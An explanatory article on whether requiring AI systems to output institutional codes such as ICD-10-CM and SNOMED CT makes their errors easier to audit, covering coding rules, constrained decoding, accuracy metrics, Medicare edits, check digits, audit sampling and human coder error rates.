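# Does using institutional controlled vocabularies make AI output easier to audit and oversee?

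## What is a controlled vocabulary, and how can an AI be made to use one?

A controlled vocabulary is an official, versioned list of permitted terms or codes with defined meanings, kept by an institution. Hospitals use such lists to record diagnoses, laboratories to name tests, and customs authorities to sort goods. People recording a fact pick an entry from the list instead of describing the fact freely, so that others can count and compare the records and base payments on them. Hospitals, insurers and lenders now ask AI systems to answer in the same codes. Whether this makes the systems' mistakes easier to find and correct depends on what the person checking a code can learn from it.

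In an invented example, a patient has part of her bowel removed. Over the next two days her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, falls from 13 to 9 grams per decilitre. She receives no transfusion, and no doctor writes the word "anaemia" in her record. A language model reads the record and returns a list of diagnosis codes that includes D62, the American code for anaemia after acute bleeding. Any program that checks codes against the current list would accept D62, but whether it belongs on her bill depends on what her doctors wrote and on a rule about laboratory results.

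The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which US law requires coders to follow, come from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, and NCHS, the federal centre for health statistics. They bar coders from reporting an abnormal laboratory result from a hospital stay "unless the provider indicates" its clinical significance. The provider is the clinician legally accountable for the diagnosis. If the provider has ordered further tests or prescribed treatment for an abnormal result, the coder may ask whether to add a diagnosis. Nobody ordered further tests or prescribed treatment for the invented patient's result, so D62 is wrong.

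The code D62 is wrong even though the patient may well be anaemic. Under the same guidelines, a code requires only the provider's statement that the condition exists, and the coder does not test that statement against clinical criteria. A code is therefore correct if it follows from the record and the rules, whether or not it describes the patient's blood accurately. An auditor who compared D62 only with the haemoglobin results would probably miss the error.

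Small changes in the wording would change the code. "Acute blood loss anemia" goes to D62, as AHA Coding Clinic's *Acute on Chronic Blood Loss Anemia* (2019) confirms, although that code's official title is "Acute posthemorrhagic anemia". Blood-loss anaemia with no further description goes to D50.0, for iron deficiency from chronic bleeding, according to the notes under D62 reproduced in AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Acute posthemorrhagic anemia D62*. CMS lists D64.9 for "Anemia, unspecified".

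| What the provider wrote or did | What the inpatient rules call for | The model's D62 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anaemia, no tests or treatment for it | No code | Wrong |
| Nothing about anaemia, but ordered iron or extra tests because of the fall | Ask the provider | Premature |
| "Anaemia" | D64.9 | Wrong |
| "Blood-loss anaemia", with no mention of the operation or of acute bleeding | D50.0 | Wrong |
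| "Acute blood-loss anaemia" | D62 | Correct |
| "Probable acute blood-loss anaemia", at discharge | D62, as if established | Correct |

The last row applies only to hospital stays. In an outpatient clinic, CMS and NCHS forbid coders to report a diagnosis that the provider calls "probable". In both settings, the documentation must support a causal link before a coder can treat a condition that followed surgery as a complication of it.

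### Classifications and terminologies

A code, such as D62, identifies a concept, which is a meaning that people may express in several different terms. A hierarchy arranges the entries from broad to narrow. In ICD-10-CM, the American diagnosis list (the International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision, Clinical Modification), chapters contain sections, sections contain three-character categories, and most categories divide further. D62 has no subdivisions, so it is a complete code, but D64 is only a heading for its subdivisions and is invalid on a bill. Some codes also need a seventh character for the type of visit. For example, S72.141D is the code for one kind of fracture of the right thigh bone, healing normally at a follow-up visit, and it is invalid without the D.

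ICD-10-CM is a classification that sorts conditions for statistics and payment, so each condition should fall in one category and the categories together should cover everything. Notes in the list keep the categories separate. What CMS and NCHS call an Excludes1 note generally forbids two codes on the same record because the conditions cannot occur together, with an exception for unrelated conditions. Full coverage requires catch-all codes, and the guidelines distinguish two kinds. An "other" code is for a condition that the record describes in detail but that has no specific code. An "unspecified" code is for a record that gives too little detail. Neither is an error in itself. If a doctor has diagnosed pneumonia but not its type, the unspecified code is accurate, and a more specific code would add a detail that the doctor has not diagnosed.

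The World Health Organization owns the parent classification, ICD-10, and authorised NCHS to develop the American version, ICD-10-CM, according to CDC. NCHS and CMS form the committee that takes proposals for changes and discusses them in public, according to CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee*. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* (2027) counts 74,879 codes in the edition that took effect on October 1, 2026, compared with about 14,000 in the predecessor that American hospitals used until 2015. The international ICD-10 has about 14,400 codes and its successor, ICD-11, has nearly 55,000, according to *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019).

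Codes are also added and removed over time. CMS's *October 2026 (2027 File) Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2026) gives Medicare's contractors a complete replacement file every year, and the date of service or discharge determines which file applies. The October 2026 edition added 190 codes and removed 30, including I42.0, the code for dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Unbound Medicine records that I42.0 became a heading with subdivisions, so the code was valid for a patient discharged on September 30 but invalid for one discharged the next day. A model that learned its codes from older records is likely to keep producing I42.0.

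SNOMED CT, the other large medical vocabulary, is a terminology, used to record what a clinician observed or did at whatever level of detail the clinician chooses. Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, put its size at more than 360,000 concepts, covering anatomy, findings, procedures and substances. Each concept has a number and a single meaning but can have many names. Ethanol, for example, is number 419442005. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes a recent revision of more than 100 concepts that involve ethanol. The editors used "ethanol" in the formal names, made "alcohol" the preferred everyday term and kept "ethyl alcohol" as a synonym where appropriate. Software can find all three by searching for the number.

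A SNOMED CT concept can also have several parents, so bacterial pneumonia is both a bacterial infection and a lung disease, whereas a classification must place it in a single chapter. The definitions are written in description logic, a formal language that lets a program work out whether one concept falls under another or whether two expressions mean the same thing, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Introduction*. An auditor can therefore search for every patient with any kind of lung infection, and the program will find the narrower concepts.

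SNOMED International, which maintains SNOMED CT, also publishes a table that maps its concepts to ICD-10 codes, so a hospital can record in one vocabulary and report in the other. New editions appear monthly, and the US National Library of Medicine's page *SNOMED CT International Edition* lists the November 2026 edition as current. The editors can also retire concepts. In July they retired eleven that recorded a patient as awaiting a procedure, because they regarded these as administrative facts.

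Other fields have their own lists. LOINC names laboratory tests. Statistical offices use the International Standard Classification of Occupations, customs officers use the Harmonized System for traded goods, and security researchers use the Common Weakness Enumeration for types of software flaw. American lenders who refuse credit have to give reasons, which they often take from a sample list in the federal rules.

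### Four ways to obtain valid codes

The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reports that software that suggests codes for human coders to review is already widely used, and that newer tools may assign codes without a coder. Developers of these tools must ensure conformance, which means that every code in the output belongs to the required vocabulary and version. They often combine two or more of four common methods to do this.

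The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to answer in ICD-10-CM codes for the 2027 fiscal year. The model then writes codes from what it learned in training. This takes almost no effort and works with any model, but nothing prevents the model from writing I42.0 or a plausible string that never existed.

In retrieve and select, a search program first takes phrases from the record and looks up candidate codes in the current list. The model then chooses among them. Human coders work in much the same order: CMS and NCHS tell them to find the term in the alphabetical index and then verify the code in the full list, and warn that starting in the full list leads to errors. If the software accepts only choices from the candidates, every code in the output will be on the current list. The search is the weak point, because the model cannot choose the right code if the search doesn't return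 it, even if the model has interpreted the record correctly.

Constrained decoding restricts a language model's output as it is generated. The model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of a word or number, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program that holds the code list blocks any token that could not lead to a permitted code. For example, the program makes the model end the code after "D62" but continue after "D64", which is only a heading. The output is then certain to be a permitted code, provided the program holds the right edition of the list. The model must always output a code unless the designers have added an option such as "no code applies".

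The fourth method is to train a model on many records together with the codes that human coders gave them. One older design has a separate output for each code, so it cannot produce a code that is not on the list, but adding the 190 codes of October 2026 would require new outputs and new training. A trained model that writes its codes as text can still produce codes that are not on the list. Both kinds of model also learn the coders' habits, perhaps including coding low haemoglobin without a doctor's diagnosis.

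A developer can add a check after any of these and reject or regenerate whatever fails. Challa and colleagues applied three such checks to invented lung-cancer records written by language models. The checks required a complete set of fields, terms that match SNOMED CT, and cancer stages that follow the official staging rules. Without them, 29.9% of records had faulty fields and 20.1% had a clinically invalid stage. With all three running, the field check rejected 148 of 512 records and the vocabulary check rejected another 24. The staging check rejected none, because the only model that broke the staging rules had already failed the field check. Because the patients were invented, the experiment could test only whether records were well formed and possible, not whether they were true.

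In the same experiment, adding passages from medical papers to the prompt raised one model's pass rate at the gate by 12.5 percentage points, left a second model's unchanged, and made a third model's output collapse. Looking up candidate codes is a different use of search, but the result suggests that developers should test retrieval on each model before relying on it. Challa and colleagues also point out that constrained decoding works on one token at a time and does not enforce rules that span several fields, so each part of a cancer stage can be a permitted value while the parts contradict one another.

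### Counting the errors

When a model codes a record, it can assign a correct code, an invalid code that does not exist in the required edition, or a valid but wrong code, as with D62 for the invented patient. It can also omit a code that it should have assigned. A program with the code list finds every invalid code instantly. A reviewer has to read at least the part of the record that bears on a code to find out that it is valid but wrong. Omissions are harder still to find, because the reviewer has no code to start from and has to search the whole record.

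Researchers measure these errors against a reference coding, usually the codes that expert coders gave the same record. Suppose the experts give the bowel patient four codes: cancer of the sigmoid colon (C18.7), high blood pressure (I10), type 2 diabetes (E11.9) and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat (I48.91). The model returns the first three and D62. All four of its codes are valid, so conformance is perfect. Three are correct, but D62 is wrong and the code for atrial fibrillation is missing.

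Precision is the share of the model's codes that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference codes that the model found, also 3 of 4. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.75

Jaccard agreement is the number of codes the two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across both. The lists share three codes and contain five distinct codes between them, so the result is 0.6. Jaccard is lower than F1 whenever the lists overlap only partly, so if one study reports F1 and another reports Jaccard, their figures can differ even when performance is identical.

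F1 also does not show which kind of error a model makes. If the model had left out D62 and returned only the three correct codes, precision would rise to 1, recall would stay at 0.75 and F1 would be about 0.86. If it had returned all four reference codes and four wrong ones, recall would be 1, precision 0.5 and F1 about 0.67. A hospital worried about false claims will look at precision, and a registry that must not miss cases will look at recall.

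Averages over many records need the same care. Suppose a common code belongs on 99 records and a rare code on one, and a model always finds the common code but never the rare one. Its recall is 0.99 if all assignments are pooled (the micro average) and 0.5 if each code counts equally (the macro average). Challa and colleagues prefer macro F1 for cancer staging because the choice of treatment depends on identifying the less common stages correctly.

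An accuracy figure is meaningless unless accuracy is defined. A model that returned no codes for the bowel patient would still be right about 74,875 of the 74,879 codes in the list, or more than 99.99%. GAO repeats one developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy at a health system with five hospitals, but doesn't explain how the developer calculated it. GAO also notes that there are few independent studies of these tools.

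Kappa answers a different question, how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Let two coders decide on 100 records whether D62 applies. Both say yes on 5, both say no on 85, and they split on 10, with each saying yes alone on 5. They agree on 90% of the records. But each says yes a tenth of the time, so two people deciding at random at those rates would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

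κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The figure is much less impressive than 90%. It also measures only agreement, so two coders who make the same mistakes can reach a kappa of 1.

### Audit and oversight

An audit is a later check of outputs, usually a sample, against the source records and the rules. Oversight means a responsible person can understand an output, notice that it is wrong, and correct or stop it in time. For the bowel patient, an audit might come the following spring, when an insurer pulls fifty records with D62 and compares each with its notes. Oversight happens on the day of coding, when a coder who sees D62 on the screen has to notice that no doctor diagnosed anaemia and be able to remove the code before the bill goes out.

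The European Union's AI Act covers record-keeping and human oversight in separate articles. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace situations that may create a risk and monitor how the system works in use. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. Neither article requires coded output.

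These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Software that only prepares hospital bills may fall outside both groups.

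Codes fit the first article more readily than the second. A log entry with the code D62, the edition of the code list, the time and the model version takes up one line, and an auditor can sort a million such lines. The coder at the screen also needs to know whether the patient's record contains a doctor's diagnosis of anaemia, and where, but the log entry doesn't include this.

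## What can be checked in coded output that cannot be checked in free text?

The model that read the bowel patient's record could have written "haemoglobin fell after surgery, in keeping with acute blood loss" instead of D62. A doctor would understand that sentence, but a program could do little with it, because there is no list of permitted sentences and the model could express the same idea in dozens of ways. A program can run several checks on D62 using the edition of the code list and a few facts from the admission form, without opening the medical record.

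### Looking the code up

The simplest check is whether the code is on the list. CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025) describes how Medicare does this for inpatient bills. A program called the Medicare Code Editor compares the admitting diagnosis, the principal diagnosis, up to 24 further diagnoses and up to 25 procedures with a table of valid codes. If a code is missing from the table, the contractor handling the claim returns the bill to the hospital, where staff must check the record and enter the correct code.

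The software holds several editions of its tables and chooses one by the discharge date, so it rejects I42.0 only for patients discharged since that code became a heading. A hospital can run the same lookup on a language model's codes as the model produces them.

A lookup in the right edition of the vocabulary finds every invalid code and flags no valid ones. Few other checks on AI output are as reliable, but how much a lookup helps depends on how often models write invalid codes.

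Software can also check free text against a vocabulary by translating it into codes first. Challa and colleagues did this with their invented cancer records, using an online service that matches phrases to SNOMED CT concepts. But when a phrase has no match, somebody has to find out whether the model made up a term or the service failed to recognise a real one. This isn't necessary when the model returns the code itself.

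### The check digit

SNOMED CT identifies concepts by long numbers, and SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* warns that the digits don't indicate a concept's meaning. An experienced coder may notice that an ICD-10-CM code starts with the wrong letter for a heart condition, but nobody can tell by looking at a SNOMED CT number that it belongs to the wrong disease. The last digit of the number is a check digit, which the editors calculate from the other digits. According to SNOMED International's *Check-digit*, it is meant to detect errors in typing or transmitting the number.

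SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* sets out the method, which J. Verhoeff published in 1969. A program reads the number's digits from right to left and keeps a running value that starts at 0. At each step, it looks up the digit and its position in a table to get a replacement digit. It then looks up the running value and the replacement digit in a second table to get the new running value. The number passes if the final value is 0.

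The number for ethanol is 419442005. Its rightmost digit, 5, stays 5 in that position, and combining 0 with 5 gives 5. The next digit, 0, becomes 1, and combining 5 with 1 gives 9. The table shows the rest of the calculation, and the same calculation for 419342005, in which the fourth digit from the left is wrong.

| Position from the right | Ethanol: digit → replacement | Running value | Altered number: digit → replacement | Running value |
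|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 → 5 | 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 → 1 | 9 | 0 → 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 → 5 | 4 | 0 → 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 → 1 | 0 | 2 → 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 → 1 | 1 | 4 → 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 → 5 | 6 | **3 → 6** | **7** |
| 7 | 9 → 5 | 1 | 9 → 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 → 4 | **0 (passes)** | 4 → 4 | **1 (fails)** |

A single wrong digit always makes a number fail, because once the two running values differ, identical digits can never make them equal again. The method also detects two neighbouring digits that have been swapped, because the order in which values are combined affects the result: 5 with 1 gives 9, but 1 with 5 gives 6. SNOMED International estimates that the method misses 2% to 3% of the errors people make with numbers, mostly added or dropped digits.

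That estimate comes from a study of 12,000 human errors, and a language model may make different ones. The check is much weaker if the model invents a number, because only one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a random number has a one in ten chance of passing. SNOMED CT numbers can also have up to 18 digits, so far more possible numbers pass than there are concepts. The numbers of retired concepts pass too, including those of the eleven concepts the editors withdrew in July.

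A lookup in the full list rejects invented and retired numbers. It also returns the concept's name, which a reviewer can compare with the record. The check digit is mainly useful where the software has no copy of the list, such as when someone pastes numbers into a spreadsheet. LOINC's codes for laboratory tests have a simpler check digit (LOINC, 2023), and ICD-10-CM codes have none.

### Rules that compare a code with other facts

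A lookup accepts any real code, even one that makes no sense for the patient. Rule checks can find some of these errors by comparing a code with the patient's age, the length of the stay or the other codes on the bill. Medicare calls such rules "edits". The Medicare Code Editor applies one set to inpatient bills. For doctors' services and outpatient care, contractors use the National Correct Coding Initiative, which has more than 4.5 million edits, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

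| What the rule compares | A bill that fails | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and age | A 78-year-old gives birth | The diagnosis or the age |
| Procedure and length of stay | More than 96 hours on a ventilator in a two-day stay | The procedure or the dates |
| Diagnosis and its place on the bill | Family history of a disease as the main reason for admission | The choice of principal diagnosis |
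| Two procedures | Removal of the same uterus through the vagina and through the abdomen | At least one of the procedures |
| Procedure and quantity | Trimming of 13 toenails | The count |
| Add-on and main procedure | An add-on for vertebral surgery with a main code for disc removal | Either code |

CMS's *General Correct Coding Policies* (2026), a manual for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, calls the two operations on the uterus mutually exclusive. A failed edit shows only that two entries conflict. If a 78-year-old appears to have given birth, a clerk may have mistyped her year of birth, so someone still has to open the record to find out which entry to correct.

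Some edits catch claims that cannot be true. A patient cannot have two "initial days" on a ventilator on the same date, so CMS treats that limit of one as absolute, according to its *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026). Other limits are clinical benchmarks, and a contractor may pay for more on appeal if the records show that the provider delivered the extra services, coded them correctly and had a medical reason for them. CMS sets the limits high enough to allow for what is medically likely in most settings, so an error within that range goes through. For example, a bill for ten toenails would presumably pass even if the podiatrist had trimmed two.

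Edits change even faster than codes. *Quarterly code edits are out* (Scott, 2026) reports that the April 2026 update added more than 3,750 forbidden pairs and 121 quantity limits, and deleted more than 4,800 pairs. An auditor who tests last year's output against this year's rules will flag entries that were allowed at the time. CMS can also switch an edit off. Until October 1, 2024, the Medicare Code Editor rejected diagnoses that did not fit the patient's recorded sex. A hospital that relied on that check to catch a prostate diagnosis on a woman's bill now needs its own rule.

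Rules can detect vagueness as well as contradiction. Since April 2022, the Medicare Code Editor has flagged certain "unspecified" diagnosis codes when a more exact code exists that gives the location, such as the left or right side of the body. The hospital must then supply the side or state why it cannot. A program checking free text would have to work out from the wording that a detail was missing.

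A few rules even reveal omitted codes. An add-on code describes extra work done during a larger procedure, so an add-on billed alone suggests that the main procedure's code is missing. The Medicare Code Editor also returns bills that list certain principal diagnoses without a secondary diagnosis. These rules work because one code implies another. Nothing on the bowel patient's bill implies that she has atrial fibrillation, so no edit would flag that the model left it out.

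Similar checks are possible wherever official definitions specify how entries must relate. Under the staging rules that Challa and colleagues used, a lung cancer that has spread to distant organs must be stage IV. A program can therefore identify a record that combines distant spread with stage II as wrong without any other information about the patient.

No set of rules catches every error. CMS acknowledges in its *Introduction for Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Policy Manual* (2026) that the edits do not cover every improper combination of codes, and it tells providers to code correctly even where no edit exists. Contractors do not apply the code-pair edits to hospitals' inpatient bills. The bowel patient's D62 passes the inpatient checks because the code is valid, she is an adult, and the diagnosis is neither a duplicate nor listed in a position where it is not allowed.

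### Counting

Codes also let an auditor look for patterns across many patients. Suppose a hospital updates its model in March, and the share of surgical patients with D62 rises from 4% to 9% within a month. No single bill looks odd, but a simple monthly count shows the jump. The auditor can then compare the old and new models on the same records and list every patient for whom only one of them assigned D62. The count cannot show which rate is right, since the old model may have missed real cases, but it tells the auditor which records to read. (Claims data have exposed real shifts of this kind, which the section on payment describes.)

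With free text, the auditor would first have to decide which sentences count as a diagnosis of acute blood-loss anaemia. A keyword search would miss "Hb drop post-op" and include "no sign of anaemia". A language model could sort the sentences, but its errors would mix with those of the model being audited.

An overall agreement rate can hide large differences between categories. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) examined a language-model pipeline that reads clinical notes from an urban medical centre and extracts patients' social circumstances in 28 categories, including housing, substance use and safety. People had annotated 81 notes for every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% in the weakest category to 100% in the strongest.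 A hospital that knew only the overall rate might rely on the pipeline in a category where it disagrees with the annotators about two times in five.

Each category's figure is based on only 81 notes, so the true rate behind the 58% could plausibly be between about 47% and 69%. Human annotations can also be wrong. Even so, the gap between the weakest category and the average is too large for chance to explain in a single category.

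Zhou and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find such weak spots without paying experts to annotate everything. They built a program that chose cases to check one at a time, using the results of earlier checks to predict where the pipeline would make its next error. The program's input was a numerical representation of the text, without the category labels. It still tended to sample a category more often when the pipeline was less accurate there (correlation −0.84).

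Choosing cases this way breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistics, because an auditor who hunts for errors and stops on finding some will make any system look bad. Zhou and colleagues solved this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the pipeline is at least 83% accurate in every group that makes up 5% or more of the cases. If the auditor suspects that the pipeline is only 60% accurate in one group, each wrong answer from that group multiplies the money by 0.40 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.35, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.72.

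If the pipeline's accuracy in the group is really 83%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.83 × (0.60 ÷ 0.83) + 0.17 × (0.40 ÷ 0.17) = 0.60 + 0.40 = 1

The auditor then cannot profit on average, whichever cases they pick and whenever they stop. The chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is then at most 5%, so an auditor who reaches 20 can conclude that a weak group exists. Four wrong answers in a row would be enough, since they multiply the money by about 31. In the best-performing version, the program also adjusted the size of its bets as results came in, and some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

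The method doesn't measure average accuracy, because the auditor seeks out difficult cases. A system can also pass because the auditor's search missed its weaknesses. In simulations with science questions, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a serious weakness in chemistry.

The experiment only partly supports the case for fixed categories. The 28 categories made it possible to score the pipeline and report where it failed, but the program found the weak areas from the text alone. The scoring also does not require official categories, since a hospital could use its own list for an internal audit. An official vocabulary becomes valuable when a regulator wants to compare hospitals, or when a hospital changes supplier and wants to compare the new system's errors with the old one's.

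### Sampling

To learn how often codes are wrong, an auditor has to compare some of them with the records. Suppose the auditor draws 300 codes at random from a year's output and finds no errors. The error rate need not be zero. If a share *p* of all codes is wrong, the chance that 300 random codes are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

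(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the codes are wrong. When a sample contains no errors, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. A hospital that assigns a million codes a year could still have nearly 10,000 errors. If the auditor had found three errors instead of none, the upper bound would be about 2.6%.

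The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of them could find no errors in 300 codes even if nearly 2% were wrong. The result also applies only to the codes as a whole. If three of the 300 were D62 and all three were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for D62 would be 63%. Coded output has an advantage over free text here, because the auditor can pull every D62 from the year and sample 300 of them.

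A sample of assigned codes cannot reveal omitted ones, however large it is. If a model codes 1,000 records and every code it assigns is correct, but it leaves out atrial fibrillation for 200 patients who have it, an auditor who checks every assigned code will find no errors. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen records in full should find about 20 with the omission. The auditor has to draw those records from the list of admissions, because the coded output leaves out any patient for whom the model returned nothing.

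Reading whole records takes far more work than checking single codes, and audits are often designed around the codes. Medicare pays private insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses. According to MedPAC, Medicare's main audits of these payments check whether medical records support the diagnosis codes that the insurers submitted. This suits a payer worried about unsupported claims, but a hospital that wants to know whether its AI system overlooks illnesses needs to read a sample of whole records for illnesses that were not coded.

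### What only the record can settle

Medicare still makes many improper payments despite extensive automatic checking of bills. Its contractors processed more than 1.1 billion bills under the traditional programme in fiscal year 2023. For fiscal year 2025, Medicare's error-testing programme estimated that 6.55% of payments under the traditional programme, or $28.8 billion, were improper. MedPAC attributes most of these errors to insufficient documentation. Many of the codes may have been correct, so the figure is not a rate of wrong codes. But a program that checks only the bill cannot distinguish a correct code with missing paperwork from a false one.

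Automated checks also cannot distinguish the bowel patient's D62 code from that of a woman in the next bed whose surgeon did write "acute blood-loss anaemia". Both codes pass the lookup and every edit check, and both add one to the monthly count, but only the second is correct.

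## How often do trained people assign the wrong code or disagree?

When an auditor reads the record to decide whether D62 belongs on a bill, that decision becomes the standard for judging the AI system, so the audit is only as reliable as the auditor. Researchers have studied human reliability by having experts re-code old records, which gives an error rate, and by having several people code the same records, which gives a rate of agreement.

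### Re-coding old records

One of the highest error rates comes from a Malaysian teaching hospital. For *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* (Zafirah, Nur and colleagues, 2018), an outside coder with more than 30 years of experience re-coded 464 of the hospital's records from 2013. At least one diagnosis or procedure code differed from the hospital's in 415 of them (89.4%). The main diagnosis differed in 49.8% of the records and the secondary diagnoses in 81.3%. Software uses these codes to place each stay in a payment group, a category of similar cases with a single price. The new codes moved 307 of the 415 records (74%) into a different group.

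Azzeri, Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, found fewer errors in 445 records from 2023, also from a Malaysian teaching hospital. They checked only the main diagnosis. A medical officer and a coding expert chose the correct code without seeing the original, and a third expert settled any disagreement. The hospital's four coders had assigned the wrong code in 105 records (23.6%). For comparison, the paper cites a 2012 systematic review by Burns and colleagues, which found a median accuracy of 83.2% and a range of 50.5% to 97.8%.

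In Norway, where hospital doctors assign the codes, the national audit office examined about 600 admissions at ten hospitals, half for pneumonia and half for a hip replacement. Two teams of specialists each reviewed every admission and then agreed on a single answer. The main diagnosis was wrong for 41% of the pneumonia patients but only 5% of the hip patients, according to *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of medical coding practice* (2017).

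The specialists had expected this gap. Many of the hip patients were otherwise healthy and having planned operations, and the conditions that lead to a hip replacement are easy to diagnose. Pneumonia patients more often have several illnesses, and the doctor has to decide which one the hospital mainly treated. For 16% of the pneumonia patients, the record showed a different main condition. Another 25% did have pneumonia, but the code misstated its cause, for example by leaving it unspecified when the record pointed to bacteria.

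Sweden's best-known figure for coding errors measures whether hospitals put the right code first. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, write that 22% of main diagnoses in Swedish hospital cancer care were wrong. They cite Jacobsson and Serdén's *Kodningskvalitet i patientregistret* (2013), a report for the National Board of Health and Welfare, which found that hospitals coded 78% of inpatient cancer treatments correctly, with the treatment as the main diagnosis. Jacobsson and Serdén ran rule checks on the national patient register, much like Medicare's edits, without opening any patient records. The other 22% therefore broke a rule about which code goes first, and the patients may well have had the cancers that the codes described.

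Other researchers have compared the Swedish register with patient records, one diagnosis at a time. Everhov and Olén (2025) report a median positive predictive value of 84%. This measure, also called precision, excludes patients who had the disease but never received the code.

*Impact of Inaccurate Clinical Coding on Financial Outcome* (Albagmi, Alshammari and Srinivasan, 2024) found the wrong code for the main diagnosis in 26.8% of records at a hospital in Najran, Saudi Arabia.

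### Why the rates differ so widely

| Study | Original coders | Who set the reference coding | Wrong main diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafirah and colleagues | Hospital coders | One senior coder, from the full case notes | 49.8% |
| Azzeri and colleagues | Four hospital coders | A medical officer and a coding expert, from the discharge summary | 23.6% |
| Office of the Auditor General of Norway, pneumonia | Doctors | Two specialist teams | 41% |
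| Office of the Auditor General of Norway, hip replacement | Doctors | Two specialist teams | 5% |
| Albagmi and colleagues | Hospital coders | Staff of the records department | 26.8% |

Checking only the main diagnosis can't explain why Azzeri and colleagues found a lower error rate than the earlier Malaysian study, as they suggest, because the 49.8% they compare it with also covers only the main diagnosis. Part of the gap may come from the documents used. Azzeri and colleagues' reviewers worked from the discharge summary, a doctor's short account of the stay, while the senior coder in 2018 read the full case notes. If the summary lists only "pneumonia" but a doctor named the bacterium in a note on the third day, the unspecified code is right by the summary and wrong by the full notes. The two samples are also ten years apart, and a single reviewer who can see the existing codes may judge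 them differently from two people who can't.

Whether errors are counted per record or per code matters even more. A record counts as wrong if it contains even one wrong code, so long records nearly always fail. If a record has ten codes and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. About 89% of such records would contain an error, close to the 89.4% in Malaysia, even though 80% of the codes would be correct.

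Error rates also depend on how exact a code has to be. The Norwegian figure of 5% for hip patients counts only those whose record described a different condition from the one coded. For another 14%, the hospital coded the right condition but got the final character wrong, usually because it confused arthritis in one hip with arthritis in both or misstated the cause. Including these errors would raise the rate to 19%. The Norwegian auditors considered these errors less serious because international statistics use only the first three characters and the last one rarely changes the payment.

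Training may also matter. Chomutare and colleagues note that coding is a profession with its own curriculum in the United States and the United Kingdom, but in Scandinavia junior doctors usually assign the codes and medical secretaries check them. When the Office of the Auditor General of Norway surveyed 887 doctors, 79% said insufficient training was an important cause of coding errors, and 72% said insufficient time was. But in Malaysia, Azzeri and colleagues found no significant difference between coders with and without a degree, or between those with more and less than ten years' service. The study included only four coders, so it could have missed a real difference.

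The clearest factor in the coders' accuracy in that study was how well the doctor had filled in the discharge summary. Coders were right 81% of the time when the summary stated a main diagnosis in full, but about 40% of the time when the diagnosis was missing, illegible or vague (for example, "unwell"). An AI system that reads the same summaries will face the same problem, and a better model can't supply a diagnosis that the doctor never wrote down.

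### Secondary diagnoses

Coders have more discretion over secondary diagnoses, a patient's conditions other than the main one, because they decide how many to list. Norwegian rules allow a hospital to report a condition only if it mattered during the stay and a doctor recorded why. Applying that standard, the auditors removed 37% of the secondary diagnoses for pneumonia patients and 58% for hip patients.

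They also added 172 conditions that the hospitals had left out for pneumonia patients, which made up 26% of the corrected list. Hospitals had reported 2.7 secondary diagnoses per pneumonia patient, and 51% of those were correct. The corrected list had 2.3 per patient. Precision was therefore 0.51, and recall was roughly 0.51 × 2.7 ÷ 2.3, or 0.6.

Many of the deleted diagnoses were probably true. The auditors thought they could have let many of them stand if the doctors had documented their reasoning better. For example, doctors give fluids through a drip both to treat dehydration and to prevent it. Under the Norwegian guidance, fluids on the medication list are not enough to justify the code. The doctor must have written that the patient was dehydrated, just as an American doctor must have written that the bowel patient was anaemic.

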